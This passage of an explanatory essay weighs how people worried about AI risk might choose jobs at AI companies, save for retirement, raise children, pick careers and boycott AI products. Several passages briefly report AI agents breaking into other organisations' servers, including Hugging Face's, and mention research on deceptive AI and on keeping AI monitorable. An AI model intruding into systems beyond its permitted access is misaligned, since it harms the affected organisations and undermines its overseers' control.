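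If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for how the world turns out. A theory that requires George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome alienates him from his own actions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

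Jonathan Glover had more sympathy for judging choices by their outcomes. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's declaration that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Glover worried that someone who follows this rule may care more about his own moral purity than about the people who suffer. But he also thought that people who say "someone else will do it" often overlook side effects, such as the way one refusal encourages others.

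Glover also attacked the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each claims to have done no harm, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Similarly, if thousands of employees each bring AGI forward by a few hours, the hours add up.

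80,000 Hours thinks that "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak defence for taking these jobs. An employer who chooses the engineer over the next candidate probably expects her to do the work better, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes the harm worse. The companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of skilled people. If she believes the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives her a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else will.

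Suppose she is considering a capabilities job in which she would do 100 units of harm. She would donate part of her salary, which would do 10 units of good, and a replacement would donate nothing. The effect of taking the job depends on what would happen without her:

| If she refuses the job | Harm done without her | Harm she adds by accepting | Overall effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills it | 0 | 100 | −90 |
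| A replacement does half as much | 50 | 50 | −40 |
| A replacement does 80% as much | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| A replacement does 90% as much | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A replacement does the same | 100 | 0 | +10 |
| A keener replacement does more | 140 | −40 | +50 |

She breaks even only if the replacement would do 90% of the harm. If the replacement would do 50%, the harm she adds is still five times the good her donations do. More generally, accepting does good overall only if the replacement would do more than 1 − *B*/*H* of the harm, where *B* is the good she does with the job and *H* is the harm. The last row is George's situation, but few applicants have a well-informed older colleague to tell them about the rival candidate.

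The table leaves out the chain of further replacements that begins when the rejected candidate looks for work elsewhere in the industry. In the standard economic model of a labour market, one more person looking for work in an industry lowers pay slightly, so companies hire more people and some existing workers leave. The share of a job that the newcomer adds is

*D* / (*D* + *S*)

where *D* is the percentage by which companies expand hiring when pay falls by 1%, and *S* is the percentage of workers who leave. If both are 1, she adds half a job and therefore 50 units of harm. If skilled people are so scarce that *S* is only 0.25, she adds 80. Nobody seems to have measured these numbers for AI researchers, but 80,000 Hours' observations about pay and hiring point towards the higher figure.

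An applicant who discounts the harm of a job because someone else would take it has to discount the good too. Suppose a safety job does 30 units of good through research and 20 units of harm by speeding up AI, and the runner-up would do 80% of each. By taking the job, she adds only 6 units of good and 4 of harm, so her net benefit falls from 10 units to 2. Replaceability makes a harmful job beneficial only if she would do something the runner-up wouldn't, such as donating her salary or working more carefully.

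The same defence is harder to judge for a whole company. Carlsmith notes that some developers intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic couldn't end the race by setting a good example. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, some of the harm it causes would not happen without it. Carlsmith acknowledges this effect but thinks Anthropic's benefits outweigh it.

### The dispute over OpenAI jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board

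An adviser who sends people to these companies has to make the same judgement on behalf of many applicants. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 3, 2024), Raemon argued that OpenAI had lost the right to free recruitment help. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI, but hadn't come close to providing it before disbanding the team. It had pressed departing staff into agreements not to criticise it, and a former board member, Helen Toner, had accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the board. Raemon accepted that a few people with an explicit plan might do good at OpenAI, but thought a job board was the wrong way to find them.

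80,000 Hours had heard similar complaints before. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes an earlier message to 80,000 Hours staff, complaining that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' behaviour. Some of those jobs appeared to involve lobbying or engineering support instead of safety.

The manager of the job board replied to Raemon that they had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. About a month earlier, the board had stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety but had kept those in security and direct safety work. The manager said the board recommended particular jobs without endorsing the employer, and that each listing linked to the guide on working at AI companies.

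Several commenters thought readers would see an endorsement anyway, since the website described its listings as "handpicked". Raemon pointed out that OpenAI decides which of its jobs to call alignment research, so 80,000 Hours was relying on a company it no longer trusted. Another critic asked who could do valuable safety work at OpenAI but would learn about the job only from 80,000 Hours. A defender of the listings replied that OpenAI would fill the jobs regardless, and that it was better for people who cared about safety to apply.

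80,000 Hours kept the safety and security listings and rewrote the disclaimers. This seems a reasonable compromise for security jobs, which do good even at a badly run company if they stop criminals or hostile governments from stealing its models. It is less convincing for research jobs, because researchers depend much more on managers to provide computing power and act on the results. The listings probably have little effect on the best-informed candidates but may have more effect on undecided people, who most need to know what happened to the previous team.

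These choices matter more now that the board concentrates on AI. In July it stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Other boards provide less context. The effective altruism *Opportunities Board* has listed an alignment research job at OpenAI with the label "Direct high impact on an important cause".

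### What a resignation achieves and what it gives up

Jacob Coxon, whose warning opened the public argument in September 2026, left the AI industry when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a new model on enormous amounts of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt locked in a race. Coxon urged researchers at other companies not to carry on just because "it's happening anyway".

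Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called him correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as believing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building AI.

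The direct effect of losing Coxon's work was probably tiny. On the figures used earlier, losing one capabilities researcher delays AGI by about six hours, or less if the company hires a replacement. The attention Coxon drew mattered far more. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts got 28 times as many views within five days as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI did in 2024. It is much harder to say whether the posts changed what any company did, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already under pressure. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and more than 1,300 employees at AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow development.

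Coxon was more believable because leaving cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was predicting that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, which is weaker evidence than an eyewitness account of misconduct.

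The people who stayed at the company also helped Coxon. Readers might have dismissed a 27-year-old who had been there for four months, but Hubinger and Marks could confirm much of what he wrote because they still worked there. If everyone who shared his fears had already left, nobody inside could have backed him up.

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose releasing a dangerous model, and 20 of those 30 resign. Opponents then make up about 13% of the remaining researchers, down from 30%. The resignations might still be worthwhile if they lead a government to intervene, but later public resignations will probably attract less attention than the first.

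When a senior safety researcher leaves a company, it may close their whole team. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The departures may not have caused the closures, since leaders also leave when a company has already stopped supporting their work. Leike, for example, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Even so, senior researchers should ask what will happen to their team before they resign.

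Coxon had less to lose in this respect, because 80,000 Hours thinks pretraining is among the work that speeds up AI most. The advice to resign is therefore much stronger for capabilities researchers than for people like Hubinger. A safety researcher has more reason to stay while managers listen and provide resources, and should decide in advance what would show that this has stopped.

Similar reasoning applies when a company considers stopping. In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's essay, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or merely make them laugh. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

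### When the company decides who leaves

An employee who plans to stay and speak up may be dismissed. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

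Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that what the company said about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

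The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. If OpenAI is right, the case shows that safety staff need to follow confidentiality rules even when they think sharing information would help. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for the kind of outside cooperation that makes an internal safety job valuable. Either way, anyone estimating the value of such a job should include the chance that it ends early. If a safety researcher expects to do 10 units of good a year for four years, a 25% chance of dismissal at the end of each year reduces the expected total from 40 units to about 27.

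The engineer could reduce this danger by getting written answers, before she accepts an offer, about which outside organisations she may talk to and who has to approve what she shares. A security job would suit her better than most, since 80,000 Hours thinks securing powerful systems is probably beneficial however responsible the company is. One of Carlsmith's commenters put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000 a year. If she took such an offer and kept living on roughly her current bank salary, she could afford to leave.

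## Advice on saving, children, study and daily life

Savings make it easier to leave an AI company, yet some of the people who worry most about AI have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, has put nothing into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, for about ten years. In October 2026 he told a podcast host he thought it more likely than not that "we don't have a decade". Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes Soares describing his own choice, not recommending it, though some listeners will take it as advice. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, had reported a similar attitude from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who expected machines to be doing everything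 by the time he could draw on a retirement fund, if people were still around.

This kind of advice is meant to help people adapt their lives to AI risk, not to reduce that risk. The value of a choice depends on how well it would serve the engineer at the bank in each future she thinks possible, and on how likely each future is.

### Why most advisers recommend a fairly normal life

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI is very likely to wipe out everything of value if people build it soon. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) advised readers to keep saving, have children, start businesses and avoid heavy debt. A normal future might still happen, and people who haven't prepared for it will dread it. Living as if the world were about to end is fun for a week or a month, but even people who expect disaster within a decade probably have years to live first.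 It also cuts them off from friends and colleagues who are planning ahead, and makes it harder to admit a mistake because they would have so much to lose. Mowshowitz would pursue a few long-held ambitions sooner and otherwise change little.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he thought AI might cause serious changes within two to five years, and he planned for them at work but mostly ignored them at home. He saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year ahead and raised his children for a world like that of the recent past. He argued that his private choices matter most if AI turns out to be only about as transformative as the internet, because if everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how wisely he saved or brought up his children.

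He made exceptions for choices that pay off slowly. He was more willing to put up with his sore wrists than to undergo treatment that would be uncomfortable now and help later, because medicine might soon get much better. He also wondered whether he should have kept his money invested instead of buying solar panels.

Kaufman's argument is weakest for futures between the extremes. If many people lose their jobs to AI but still have to pay rent, the engineer will need her savings more than she would in a normal world.

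In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Anna Salamon (2022), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, asks what people should give up if AI risk is an emergency. She thinks this depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to finish a task, but not someone who has a year. It also depends on how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they make the mortgage payments may sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job. Someone who doesn't know what would solve the problem should maintain their health, friendships and broad skills, which are useful for many purposes.

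Salamon said she wouldn't be too surprised if the period of highest risk came within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and thought people didn't understand well how to make AI safe. She therefore wanted those working on it to have hobbies and pursue their romantic and family goals. She had seen people burn themselves out on things like random machine learning internships, and doubted that this helped. But she thought a sense of emergency could help some people drop pointless obligations, and suggested that people check whether they were building or weakening their long-term abilities.

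Her reasoning supports greater sacrifices now by a few people. A legislative aide with a month to fix an AI bill can reasonably miss some dinners, because the task and deadline are clear. The engineer hasn't yet decided how to help, so she has no such reason to neglect her health.

Mowshowitz repeats a story that US nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He gives no source, so it may not be true. If it is, the strategists may have judged the risk sensibly, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, and still have retired short of money.

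In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to LessWrong readers in November. Both people who replied argued against stopping. One had lived through the panic about the Y2K computer bug and thought the bug had done little harm because engineers worked hard to fix the software. The same person pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them.

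### How much to save

Economists have a simple way to work out how much that remaining 20% should count. Suppose the engineer has wealth *W* and saves a share *s* of it for later. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much to her as going from $40,000 to $80,000. If *q* is the probability that later spending will be of any value to her, she should choose *s* to maximise

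ln((1 − *s*)*W*) + *q* ln(*sW*)

Saving one more dollar costs her 1/((1 − *s*)*W*) in wellbeing now and gains her *q*/(*sW*) later. The best share makes the two equal, which gives

*s* = *q* / (1 + *q*)

This assumes that the present and the future are equally long. If she works for 30 years, is retired for 20, earns no interest on her savings and learns only at retirement whether she needs the money, the best share of her pay to save is 20*q* / (30 + 20*q*).

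| *q* | Share saved, two equal periods | Share of pay saved, 30 years working and 20 retired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 6% |

Her saving falls more slowly than *q* does, because the first dollars she spends in retirement are worth far more to her than the last. When *q* drops from 1 to 0.5, she should save about a third less.

*q* is the chance that she will be alive and have a use for her own money, so it can be low even if she thinks extinction is unlikely. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, describes three futures. Savings are mostly useless in a disaster, and nobody needs them in a very rich world. His savings would improve his life only in the third future, where AI somehow turns out not to be a big deal. If the engineer puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of riches for everyone at 30%,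 *q* is 0.6 and she should save about 29% of her pay.

The model leaves out investment returns, which might be very high if AI makes companies more productive. With log utility, returns don't change the two-period answer. If her savings triple, each dollar she saves buys more later, but she also needs it less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Someone more cautious, whose utility from spending *c* is −1/*c*, would save 41% in the two-period model when *q* is 0.5 and there are no returns, but 29% if savings triple.

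High returns matter more to people who want money to influence the future. Some LessWrong users think whoever owns shares when growth takes off could end up owning a meaningful fraction of resources beyond the solar system. Another user replied that an ordinary investor with $107,500 at that point would be no better off than one with $100,000, and might as well have spent the extra $7,500 on a trip to Italy.

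Mowshowitz advises against investing in any AI company that might be short of money, because the investment would help it build AI faster. In 2023 he made an exception for most of the largest technology companies, which had so much cash that their share price barely affected their plans.

### The cost of being wrong

In the basic model, everyone should save something, however small *q* is, because log utility makes having nothing to spend infinitely bad. But retired Americans normally have some income from Social Security, the state pension, even without savings. In *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, Tiarsmith (2026) invites anyone tempted to copy Soares to try living on the average retiree's benefit of $2,095 a month.

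That pension makes it possible to work out when saving nothing is reasonable. Let *b* be her yearly pension, *Y* what she can spend each year now, and *G* the amount to which a dollar grows by the time she retires. An extra dollar now adds 1/*Y* to her wellbeing. If she saves it, she can expect it to add *qG*/*b*. She should therefore save at least something if

*q* > *b* / (*GY*)

Suppose she has $120,000 a year after tax, will receive the average pension of about $25,000 a year, and can earn 5% a year above inflation for 30 years, which turns each dollar into $4.32. Then she should save something if *q* is above about 5%. If her employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. For someone with $50,000 a year and the same pension, the threshold is about 12% without a match.

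Even Soares's estimate doesn't clearly fall below these thresholds. A 50% chance of surviving each decade would mean a 12.5% chance of surviving three, although he would have no use for savings in some of the futures in which he survives. He also still has the account he opened at Google, which would supplement Social Security and gives him less reason to save more.

Stopping saving when the world turns out normal is also a much bigger mistake than saving when the world ends. Suppose the engineer normally saves $10,000 a year and her employer adds $5,000. If she stops for ten years and the world turns out normal, she will reach retirement 30 years from now with about $500,000 less. If she withdraws 4% a year, a common rule of thumb, she will have $20,000 less each year, almost as much as the average Social Security payment. If she keeps saving and the world ends, she will have missed out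 on $10,000 of spending a year, one twelfth of what she had.

Retirement accounts are also less restrictive than they look. In the United States, people who take money out early usually pay a 10% penalty plus any tax due, and Mowshowitz thinks emptying an account would take about a week. Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) recommends a Roth 401(k), in which people pay tax on their contributions but not on the growth. They can usually move the account and then withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty, although some employers make them wait until they leave the job. The account also protects the money in a bankruptcy or after a lost lawsuit. That protection is more useful to people who expect upheaval than to most, but it depends on courts and tax rules continuing to work.

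The engineer also has to consider losing her job to AI long before she retires. The model assumes she earns nothing in the later period, so if she expected to keep working, she could save less than the table suggests. The more she fears AI will take her job, the less she can reduce her savings on that basis. The commenter who had lived through Y2K gave a broader reason for being more careful with money, which was to get through the worst of whatever strange times are coming.

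Kaufman has changed his own plans since 2024. He and his wife, Julia Wise, had been giving away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to donate 81% of it. In 2026 he said they should also stop paying into their retirement accounts. He put the chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%, made up of 10% for futures in which he and his readers are dead, 10% for very good ones and 35% for strange ones in between. He asked readers not to give these numbers much weight.

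His situation is unlike most people's. After paying off their mortgage, the couple would still have about $1 million, which with rent from tenants would bring in around $100,000 a year before tax. Another contribution would add little to their comfort, and they want to give the money to causes they consider urgent rather than spend it on themselves. One reader with far smaller savings felt slightly anxious after seeing the figures and wondered whether to stop trying to donate more and instead build a more solid retirement plan. In the model above, that would be the right response, because a dollar does much more for someone with little saved.

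### Borrowing against a catastrophe

Expecting AI to kill everyone gives people much less reason to borrow than sceptics suggest when they say, as they sometimes do, that anyone who really expected this would borrow as much as they could and never pay it back. If the engineer borrows for ten years and thinks there is a 50% chance she will never have to repay, she breaks even at an interest rate of about 7.2%, because at that rate her debt doubles but she has only a 50% chance of having to repay it. Many personal loans and most credit cards charge higher rates.

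If she instead puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, near the low end of the range given by Anthropic's head of alignment, she breaks even at an interest rate of only about 1%, which hardly any lender will offer her.

Borrowing would also make a normal future much worse for her. Mowshowitz points out that someone who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay has to start preparing now, so the loan doesn't leave them with much more to spend. Someone who doesn't intend to repay risks bankruptcy if the disaster comes later than expected. He makes an exception for mortgages, which offer low fixed rates and favourable tax treatment, but notes that a house ties up money and makes it harder to move.

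A person can therefore believe the danger is serious and still refuse to risk money on it. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe has good reason to warn people or work on the problem, but much less reason to borrow at 10% interest.

### Having and raising children

People can't hedge the decision to have a child in the same way, because it is all or nothing. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder scrolling through AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on the way home from her children's elementary school and stopping abruptly in the street.

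Wise (2024) addressed the same worry in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She argued that it is fair to have a child who may not live long, provided the child is reasonably happy. She thought most children over about one were having a pretty good time, so another five or ten years would be well worth living. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. Mowshowitz agrees, adding that children give their parents hope and something to protect.

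Some people would reject the comparison because they think dying at ten is a great loss to a child and never being born is no loss at all. Wise also assumed that the worst outcome was death, and admitted she hadn't thought through the possibility of a long life in a terrible world. Someone who expects misery has a stronger reason to hesitate about having children than someone who expects sudden death.

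For the engineer, the risk to a second child depends on the same estimates she uses for her savings. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction over the next decade, the child has a 90% chance of reaching ten, considering only that risk. Kaufman suggests that people who want children might have them earlier than planned, in case they never get another chance, or later, in case genetic screening and editing give children conceived in a few years an advantage. The engineer is 34, so she can't wait very long to see whether those techniques arrive.

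Parents who work on AI safety also have less time for it. Wise accepts that some people will put family first even if their work suffers, and that others will care more about the work. She objects to treating childlessness as a sign of dedication because she thinks doing so would damage the field. Salamon worries that people who set aside their deepest personal goals lose some of their ability to care about anything, though she calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify. Mowshowitz can think of only a handful of people whose work might be important enough for him to advise them against having children.

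Wise compared ordinary schooling to training children as blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were coming. But blacksmiths kept working long after 1750, and she didn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal life, so she kept them in school. She did this partly because the pandemic had convinced her they wouldn't be happier at home. Otherwise she aimed for "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and travel, even if the children missed some lessons. This is a good way to hedge, because missing a week of school does little harm if the world stays normal.

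A parent who replied to her was planning more like the ant. They wanted to teach their children to build and repair things, and to leave them money, because they feared that people would no longer be able to get ahead by working. The two approaches compete for only a small part of a family's money, and a family can follow either without deciding which future is coming. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Futureproofing Your Child* reports that Wise and Kaufman have since become more concerned about how their children, aged 4, 9 and 11, will fare.

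Neither Wise nor Mowshowitz recommends telling children much about extinction. One of Wise's daughters used to look out the window for asteroids after learning what happened to the dinosaurs. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but thinks telling them they may not grow up would only distress them.

Wise and Soares both draw on C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis. Wise finds this helpful but thinks it undervalues trying to stop the bomb. Soares would rather the bomb found people lobbying their governments for non-proliferation treaties. A commenter on Wise's essay wondered whether survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have agreed with Lewis.

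### Leaving university early

Some students have decided that a degree will take too long. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which cites an interview with Forbes. *No Fate But What We Make*, a blog post that draws on the same interview, adds that Blair went on to write for the Center for AI Safety. The post also describes Adam Kaufman, who left Harvard to work on deceptive behaviour in AI at Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

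The post calls this a "rare dropout wave", but it names only those two students. Both left to work on AI risk, so they gained something besides free time. Reporters are less likely to find students who dropped out and then failed to get a job in AI safety.

Suppose a student has two years left of a degree. Finishing will cost $40,000 in tuition and $80,000 in lost earnings, and will then raise the student's pay by $20,000 a year, so the degree pays for itself after six years of higher pay. If the degree has a constant chance each year of becoming worthless, through extinction, automation or universal wealth, finishing is worth the cost when that chance is below about 12% a year. At 12% a year, the degree has a roughly even chance of becoming worthless within five or six years.

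Students who trust the shortest AI timelines might decide that finishing a degree isn't worthwhile, but they could take a leave of absence instead of dropping out. If they turn out to be wrong, they lose a year or two rather than the whole degree. A firm job offer also makes leaving much more reasonable, as it would in any career change. A student who quits over AI risk without an offer gives up the degree without reducing the risk.

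### Choosing work that AI will replace late

Other advice assumes that people survive but that AI does their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton thinks it will be a long time before AI matches people's physical dexterity, and Legal Cheek (2025) reported his view that "a good bet would be to be a plumber". He also said that anyone who claimed to know exactly what would happen was talking nonsense. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, replied that physical jobs would be automated too, but later. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he argued that companies would collect more data as they deployed more robots, and the robots would eventually learn the work.

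Todd thinks most students should ignore the suggestion about plumbing. In his May 2026 interview with Qureshi, he said that many white-collar jobs still pay far more, so plumbers' wages might take a long time to catch up. If a consultant earns $100,000, falling by 5% a year, and a plumber earns $60,000, rising by 3%, their pay becomes equal after just over six years. The plumber's total earnings don't catch up for about 14 years, even ignoring training time, and by then the robots Bengio described may be in use. Todd thinks AI does strengthen the case for a trade if someone was already undecided between that and college.

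Todd (2025) would rather people looked for the parts of their own field that AI does badly. He argues in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that AI makes the skills it lacks more valuable, so average wages will rise before they fall. His favourite example is radiology. The number of radiologists has grown even though programmers have predicted the end of the job for years, and radiologists earn about $500,000 a year in the United States. They spend only about a third of their time reading images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could handle about 20% more patients, and hospitals might want to hire more radiologists.

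Cash machines roughly halved the number of staff a bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for about 20 years. Then customers began banking on their phones and the jobs disappeared. People who became tellers early in that period did well, but those who started near the end didn't. If AI goes from doing a third of a job to doing all of it in five years, the good period will be much shorter than it was for tellers.

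Todd therefore recommends following demand as it shifts instead of looking for a permanently safe occupation. He favours management, social skills and judgement in messy situations, as well as jobs where customers want a human, such as caring for people. He also favours work where demand can grow a lot, like healthcare, over work like filing tax returns, which most people need only once a year.

Mowshowitz was more reluctant to name particular jobs. In 2023 he noted that past predictions about which jobs would disappear had mostly been wrong, and he told people not to leave their jobs yet. He did suggest learning to code, which looks less safe now that employers expect to need fewer junior programmers. The engineer at the bank already has experience, so she could use AI to write more of the code and spend her time deciding what the software should do and checking that it works. That would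 help her in a normal future too, and she wouldn't have to retrain.

### Preparing a household for disruption

Some people also prepare for the possibility that AI causes a pandemic or shuts down essential services without killing everyone. Household supplies would help most in these cases. A checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on things that would be useful in many emergencies, then returning to work on preventing an AI disaster.

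Others go much further. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) reprints, in Chinese, a Business Insider feature by Rob Price about AI workers changing their lives. One of them, a researcher whom Price calls Henry, thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He planned to make a shelter from a tent with air filters, with the air inside held at higher pressure to keep out an engineered virus. He expected the shelter and three years' food to cost less than $10,000. He later bought land in California for something more permanent. An entrepreneur in the same feature sells a ready-made shelter for $39,000.

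These shelters could be worth the money. US regulators value a statistical life at $10 million, and at that value a $10,000 shelter for two people is worth buying if it raises each person's chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. But the family has to notice the outbreak and get inside before anyone is infected, and the shelter would probably do nothing against a superintelligent AI that was trying to kill everyone. The shelter also has to be a better use of $10,000 than an emergency fund, which would help with the much more likely event of losing a job.

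A reader asked Kaufman about moving to Australia or New Zealand, which might be able to keep a pandemic out. He replied that he could best help prevent a pandemic by staying in Boston, and that moving would protect his family in only a small fraction of the bad futures. Instead, he was thinking about what the family could prepare at home. He also expects many good futures, and he really likes living in Boston.

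## Whether one customer's boycott of AI products makes a difference

The engineer at the bank also pays $20 a month for a chatbot. Cancelling it would take less than a minute, so this advice is among the easiest to follow. On September 9, the day after Coxon's warning, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. He would end the boycott once companies had reformed.

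An obvious objection to boycotting AI products is that no AI company will notice the loss of $20 a month. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this kind of reasoning shows that one person's choice makes no difference, mostly using driving cars and buying chicken as examples.

### One purchase among millions

The inefficacy objection is the argument that one person's contribution to a very large collective outcome makes no difference, so that person has no reason to change what they do. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, applied it to climate change. He argued that if he drove a gas-guzzling SUV for fun on a Sunday afternoon, global warming would be just as bad as if he had stayed at home. He considered a series of moral principles and concluded that none shows that individuals must reduce their emissions. He still allowed for praising people who don't waste fuel,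 since an act can be morally better without being required.

The engineer's subscription looks just as insignificant. If the company she pays has revenue of $26 billion a year, her $240 is about one part in 108 million of that.

The usual answer is that a tiny chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small one. Kagan (2011) developed this answer in *Do I Make a Difference?*, building on Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s. Kagan imagines a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25 sales. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken ordered. If crates held 100 chickens, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the expected effect would still be one chicken.

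Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered the same number if any one of them had stayed away. If 75 people buy one, each of them could have spared 25 chickens by staying away. Customers don't know the total in advance, so each purchase still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference. Kagan accepts that someone who knew there would be exactly 67 sales could buy a chicken without doing any harm, at least if the purchase didn't encourage others.

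The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose the company orders another $1 billion of chips whenever its annual revenue rises by $1 billion, which takes about 4.2 million subscriptions. If the engineer cancels hers, she has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of preventing an order, so she reduces expected spending on chips by about $240.

### Whether buffers absorb the effect

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the chance of one purchase changing production is usually far smaller than Kagan assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One extra sale would therefore lead him to print 5,000 more T-shirts only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one that month. A customer who knows Richard's sales history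 can be almost certain that this won't happen.

If Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 T-shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 T-shirts. If every total from 15,000 to 20,000 were equally likely instead, the chance would be 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect would be one T-shirt. Kagan's answer therefore works only when buyers know little about how close sales are to a threshold.

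Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's basement than Kagan's butcher. Shops throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, wholesalers keep spare stock, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise largely based on how much land and money they have. Any of these can prevent one shopper's decision from changing how many cattle are raised.

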